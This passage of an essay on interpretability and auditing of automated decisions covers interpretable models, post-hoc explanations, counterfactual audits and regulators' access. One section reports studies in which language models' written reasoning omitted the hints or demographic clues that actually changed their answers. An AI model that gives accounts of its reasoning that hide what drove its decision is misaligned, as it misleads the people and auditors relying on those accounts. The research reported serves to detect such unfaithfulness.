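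A human decision-maker may lie about the reasons for a decision or not know them. When a model makes the decision, a court can look up which data the developers used and what they told the software to predict. It can also run an applicant's file again with one fact changed. Nobody can run this test on a loan officer, because she cannot decide a case again as if she had never seen it.

All of this depends on records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require institutions to store every component of a model, including the training data, and let others examine and experiment with them. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their argument describes what a well-regulated system would allow, so it is little help to someone whose lender has kept no records or refuses to share them.

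### Using a model that people can follow

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) questions whether institutions need opaque models. She calls it a myth that a model must be less interpretable to be more accurate. She argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as age, income and missed payments.

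Her own work on New York's electrical grid is an example. The algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Because the team could interpret the results, it found false assumptions and errors in the data. Fixing them improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin also compares COMPAS, the tool that estimates reoffending, with a model of three short rules that use only a defendant's age and number of past crimes. The two are about equally accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant can check two facts much more easily than 130. Rudin adds that a company would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone could copy, so vendors have a commercial reason to prefer complexity.

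One researcher who has worked in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Others have since made broader comparisons.

Many of them test generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each variable:

prediction = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

Each g is a curve that the software fits to one variable. A loan officer can see from the income curve how the score changes as income rises.

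Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that tried both kinds of model, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more records and more variables, although their advantage shrank over time.

This supports Rudin, but the tests were fairly easy for the additive models. The median dataset had 1,400 records and seven variables, far fewer than a national lender would have. Most of the networks were also small. Where papers reported the number of hidden layers (those between input and output), 70 per cent of networks had only one. The strongest rivals on tabular data are often boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that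 these generally outperform deep neural networks on such data.

In *XNNTab* (2025), the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, varied widely across seven datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.70 and 0.72 on one dataset, but 0.22 and 0.64 on another. A new type of network that its developers describe as fully interpretable scored 0.63 on the second dataset. Better methods may therefore close much of the gap, though the developers ran this test themselves. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) similarly finds that additive neural networks often lag behind XGBoost.

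Simple models are less accurate than complex ones mostly when variables matter in combination. In the earlier lending example, high card balances and a short credit history each raised the risk of default from 5 to 6 per cent, but the two together raised it to 20. A model that only adds up separate effects can match the risk for people with neither problem or only one, but it will then predict about 7 per cent for someone with both. Developers can fix this by adding a term for the combination, but a model with many such terms may no longer be readable.

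Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that practitioners cannot check some "glass-box" models against what they know, because the models' surfaces for pairs of variables are too irregular. Koike instead restricts each pair to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six benchmarks, the restricted model was about as accurate as a standard additive model and close in accuracy to one with unrestricted pairs. A regulator should therefore ask people to try reading a model before accepting that it is interpretable.

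*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which evaluated 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that those designed to produce short, sparse models took significantly longer to train. A bank that will use such a model on thousands of people can probably accept the extra training time.

Rudin's claim is true of many datasets and false of some, and a lender cannot know which kind it has without trying to build an interpretable model. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try. Regulators could require lenders to build the best interpretable model they can, report how much accuracy it loses, and justify using anything more complex. A lender would have a weak case for a complex model that prevented three more bad loans in 10,000, but a hospital would have a strong case for an opaque model that found 50 more cancers in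 10,000 scans.

### How post-hoc explanations work

An institution that keeps its complex model can add a post-hoc explanation. Feature-attribution methods, such as the Shapley values in the earlier lending example, assign each fact in a person's file a share of the result. LIME, another popular method, makes many small changes to the file, runs each altered version through the model, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. The weights show which facts mattered most for files similar to that person's.

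A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. To find one, the software tries different changes and picks the smallest or easiest that works.

Suppose a model starts every applicant at a 2 per cent risk of default. It adds 9 percentage points for a past bankruptcy and 6 for card balances above $5,000, and the bank refuses anyone above 12 per cent. An applicant with a past bankruptcy and $5,200 in card debt is rated at 17 per cent, so the bank refuses her.

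| Method | Reason it gives |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with someone who has neither problem | Bankruptcy (9 points), then card balances (6 points) |
| LIME, varying her balances by up to $100 | Bankruptcy only |
| LIME, varying her balances by up to $1,000 | Bankruptcy and card balances |
| Counterfactual, smallest change she can make | Card balances $200 too high |

LIME misses the balances in the second row because no change of $100 takes them below $5,000. Every answer in the table is accurate for the question it addresses. Whoever configures the method chooses that question, and the applicant may never learn that other questions were possible.

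The best method depends on what she wants to do. If she hopes to reapply, the counterfactual is the most useful, because paying off $200 would reduce her risk to 11 per cent. But if the bankruptcy belongs to someone else with the same name, correcting the file would reduce her risk to 8 per cent, and the counterfactual doesn't include that option. She would pay off the $200, get her loan, and still have a false bankruptcy on her record when she next applied for credit.

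Counterfactuals also assume everything else stays the same. The bank may have replaced its model by the time she reapplies, or she may have used her savings to pay off her cards, which could lower her score in a more realistic model.

Rudin has a more basic objection to explaining one model with another. If a simple model copied a complex one perfectly, the bank could use the simple one instead. Any complex model worth keeping must therefore sometimes differ from its explanation, and an explanation that matches it in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10. The objection applies to LIME, which approximates the model, but not to a counterfactual that comes from running the model itself. Such a counterfactual is accurate but leaves out a great deal.

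An explanation can predict a model's results well while using different facts from the model. Most models of reoffending rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. A second model that uses race could therefore match many of their results, and someone might conclude that the original models use race too. Rudin thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake in part of its analysis of COMPAS. She would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

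A company can also make an explanation misleading on purpose, so an applicant needs some independent assurance that it reflects the model.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

Language models can write an explanation that reads like a loan officer's, and many now produce a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether that reasoning mentioned what had changed the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought one option was correct. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

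In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a similar problem in a task closer to real decisions, where several language models chose which job applicants to interview. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by race and sex by as much as 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. Clues such as a candidate's college were enough to produce a bias, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal it.

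Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and newer ones may do better or worse. The hints were also artificial, and a model's stated reasoning may be more faithful on a hard problem that it has to solve in steps. But a bank that asks a language model why it lowered someone's rating should treat the reply as a guess until the bank has checked it. Karvonen and Marks found the bias by changing details about the candidates and comparing the results, and an auditor can test a lending model the same way.

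### A test that needs no view inside the model

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 past loan applications and makes two copies of each, one marked female and one marked male. The copies are otherwise identical. The bank's model refuses 200 of the female copies, or 20 per cent, and 150 of the male copies, or 15 per cent. The results for each pair might look like this:

| | Male copy refused | Male copy approved | Total |
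|---|---|---|---|
| Female copy refused | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Female copy approved | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Changing the applicant's sex altered the result in 70 pairs, and the woman did worse in 60 of them. The totals alone, without the details of each pair, are enough to show that the result changed in at least 50 pairs.

If the model always gives the same result for the same file, its use of sex caused the different results in those 70 pairs, because the copies in each pair differed only in sex. Chance matters only when the auditor generalises to the bank's other applicants. If she drew the 1,000 applications at random, she can estimate the gap among all applicants at 5 percentage points, give or take about 1.6. If the model is a language model, whose answers can vary between runs, she should run each copy several times.

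The test does not show why the model treats sex as relevant, and it cannot by itself prove that anyone at the bank intended this. It also does not measure the gap between real men and women, who differ in other ways.

A bank could pass the test by deleting the field for sex. The earlier model that marked people down for employment gaps had no such field, so changing the sex on a file would not change its decision in any of the 1,000 pairs. It would still approve women less often than men. The auditor could also remove the employment gaps from the women's files, but then the two copies would differ in something that may predict default, and she could no longer attribute a different result to sex alone.

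A model that treats people more fairly can also fail the test. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college where some applicants have worse recommendation letters because their teachers are racially biased. A model with access to race could learn that these students get better grades than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. It would then fail the test because it would give different results for two files that differed only in race. A model without access to race would pass, but its predictions would reflect the teachers' bias.

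To look for stand-ins, an auditor has to compare real applicants. She can check whether men and women with similar credit records get similar results, as New York's regulator did in the Apple Card inquiry. She can also retrain the model without data on employment gaps, or with a different target, and measure how approvals and defaults change. Retraining requires the training data as well as the model.

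### Who lets the auditor in

Outsiders can rarely run these tests without the institution's help. An invented borrower has no credit history, and false statements on a loan application can be a crime. The bank could let an auditor run a copy of its model, but the bank would choose the copy. It might supply a newer version, or one with a different cut-off for refusals.

She can guard against this by choosing 500 old applications herself and rerunning them to see whether the copy reproduces the bank's original decisions. If 20 of the results differ, she either has the wrong version or has found that staff changed some results by hand. The bank's records should show which. If the bank hasn't kept old versions, she can test only today's model, which may not be the one the bank used when it refused the person complaining.

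Trade secrecy need not prevent such an audit, because a court or regulator can examine a model in confidence. A regulator that can demand access can also choose whom to inspect. An auditor paid by the bank may lose the contract if she reports too much, and the bank may decide whether anyone else reads her findings.

Some audits need only a tool's scores and the later outcomes, as with COMPAS and Epic's sepsis model. These audits can show that a tool is inaccurate or treats groups unequally, but researchers have more trouble showing which fact in a person's file caused the difference if they cannot run the tool on altered files.

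The law professor Frank Pasquale argued in 2016 that complexity is no excuse for leaving models unregulated. Even if nobody can follow a credit model, a regulator can find out what data the lender put into it and prohibit the use of some of it, such as health records. The regulator can also limit which decisions institutions may use such models for, and require that the results not disproportionately harm some groups.

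### When a test is not enough

A bank may still owe rejected applicants a reason even if an audit finds that its model is accurate and treats men and women alike. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that public agencies should give reasons partly out of respect for people's capacity to understand what happens to them and act on it. On this view, an unexplained decision does moral harm even if it is correct. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that the harm may be small and that greater efficiency can outweigh it. They make an exception for results that a person can verify independently, such as a match between two photographs of a face.

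They also worry that people will gradually understand less of what the state does as agencies adopt more such models. This long-term prediction would be hard to test. The claim about individual decisions is more persuasive, and it applies at least as strongly to a care budget as to a loan.

Different people need different explanations. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, describes systems in which officials explain individual results to the people affected, and the system's design to the public and oversight bodies. A regulator may want to know why a bank trained its model to predict missed payments instead of unpaid loans, while someone who was just refused a mortgage mostly wants to know what was wrong with her application.

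Whether a challenge needs an explanation depends on what the person is complaining about:

| Complaint | What she or her representative needs |
|---|---|
| The bank has a fact about me wrong | The facts it used, and preferably its reasons |
| The model ignored something important | A list of the model's inputs |
| It treats a woman worse than an identical man | Permission to run it on altered files |
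| The bank refuses too many women | Results by sex, and data to test alternatives |
| Its predictions are often wrong | Past predictions and later outcomes |
| The bank should make an exception for me | The reason for the refusal |
| The bank should not have counted that against me | The reason for the refusal |

A list of a model's inputs can be valuable even to someone who does not understand how the model works. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A defence lawyer who has the list can ask the judge to weigh the crime separately.

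A person who asks for an exception and the official who considers the request both need to know the reason for the decision. Strandburg notes that an official can apply a blood-alcohol limit without knowing its basis, but a judge cannot sensibly depart from a recommended sentence without knowing why the guidelines recommend it. For example, a loan officer who does not know that an employment gap caused a refusal cannot tell whether the model has already allowed for the applicant's new job.

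An audit also cannot settle whether a reason is acceptable. It might show that people who use their cards at pawn shops default more often than other customers. If a bank lowered a man's credit limit for shopping at one, he could accept that finding and still argue that the bank should not judge him by where he shops. He can make that argument only if he finds out why his limit fell.
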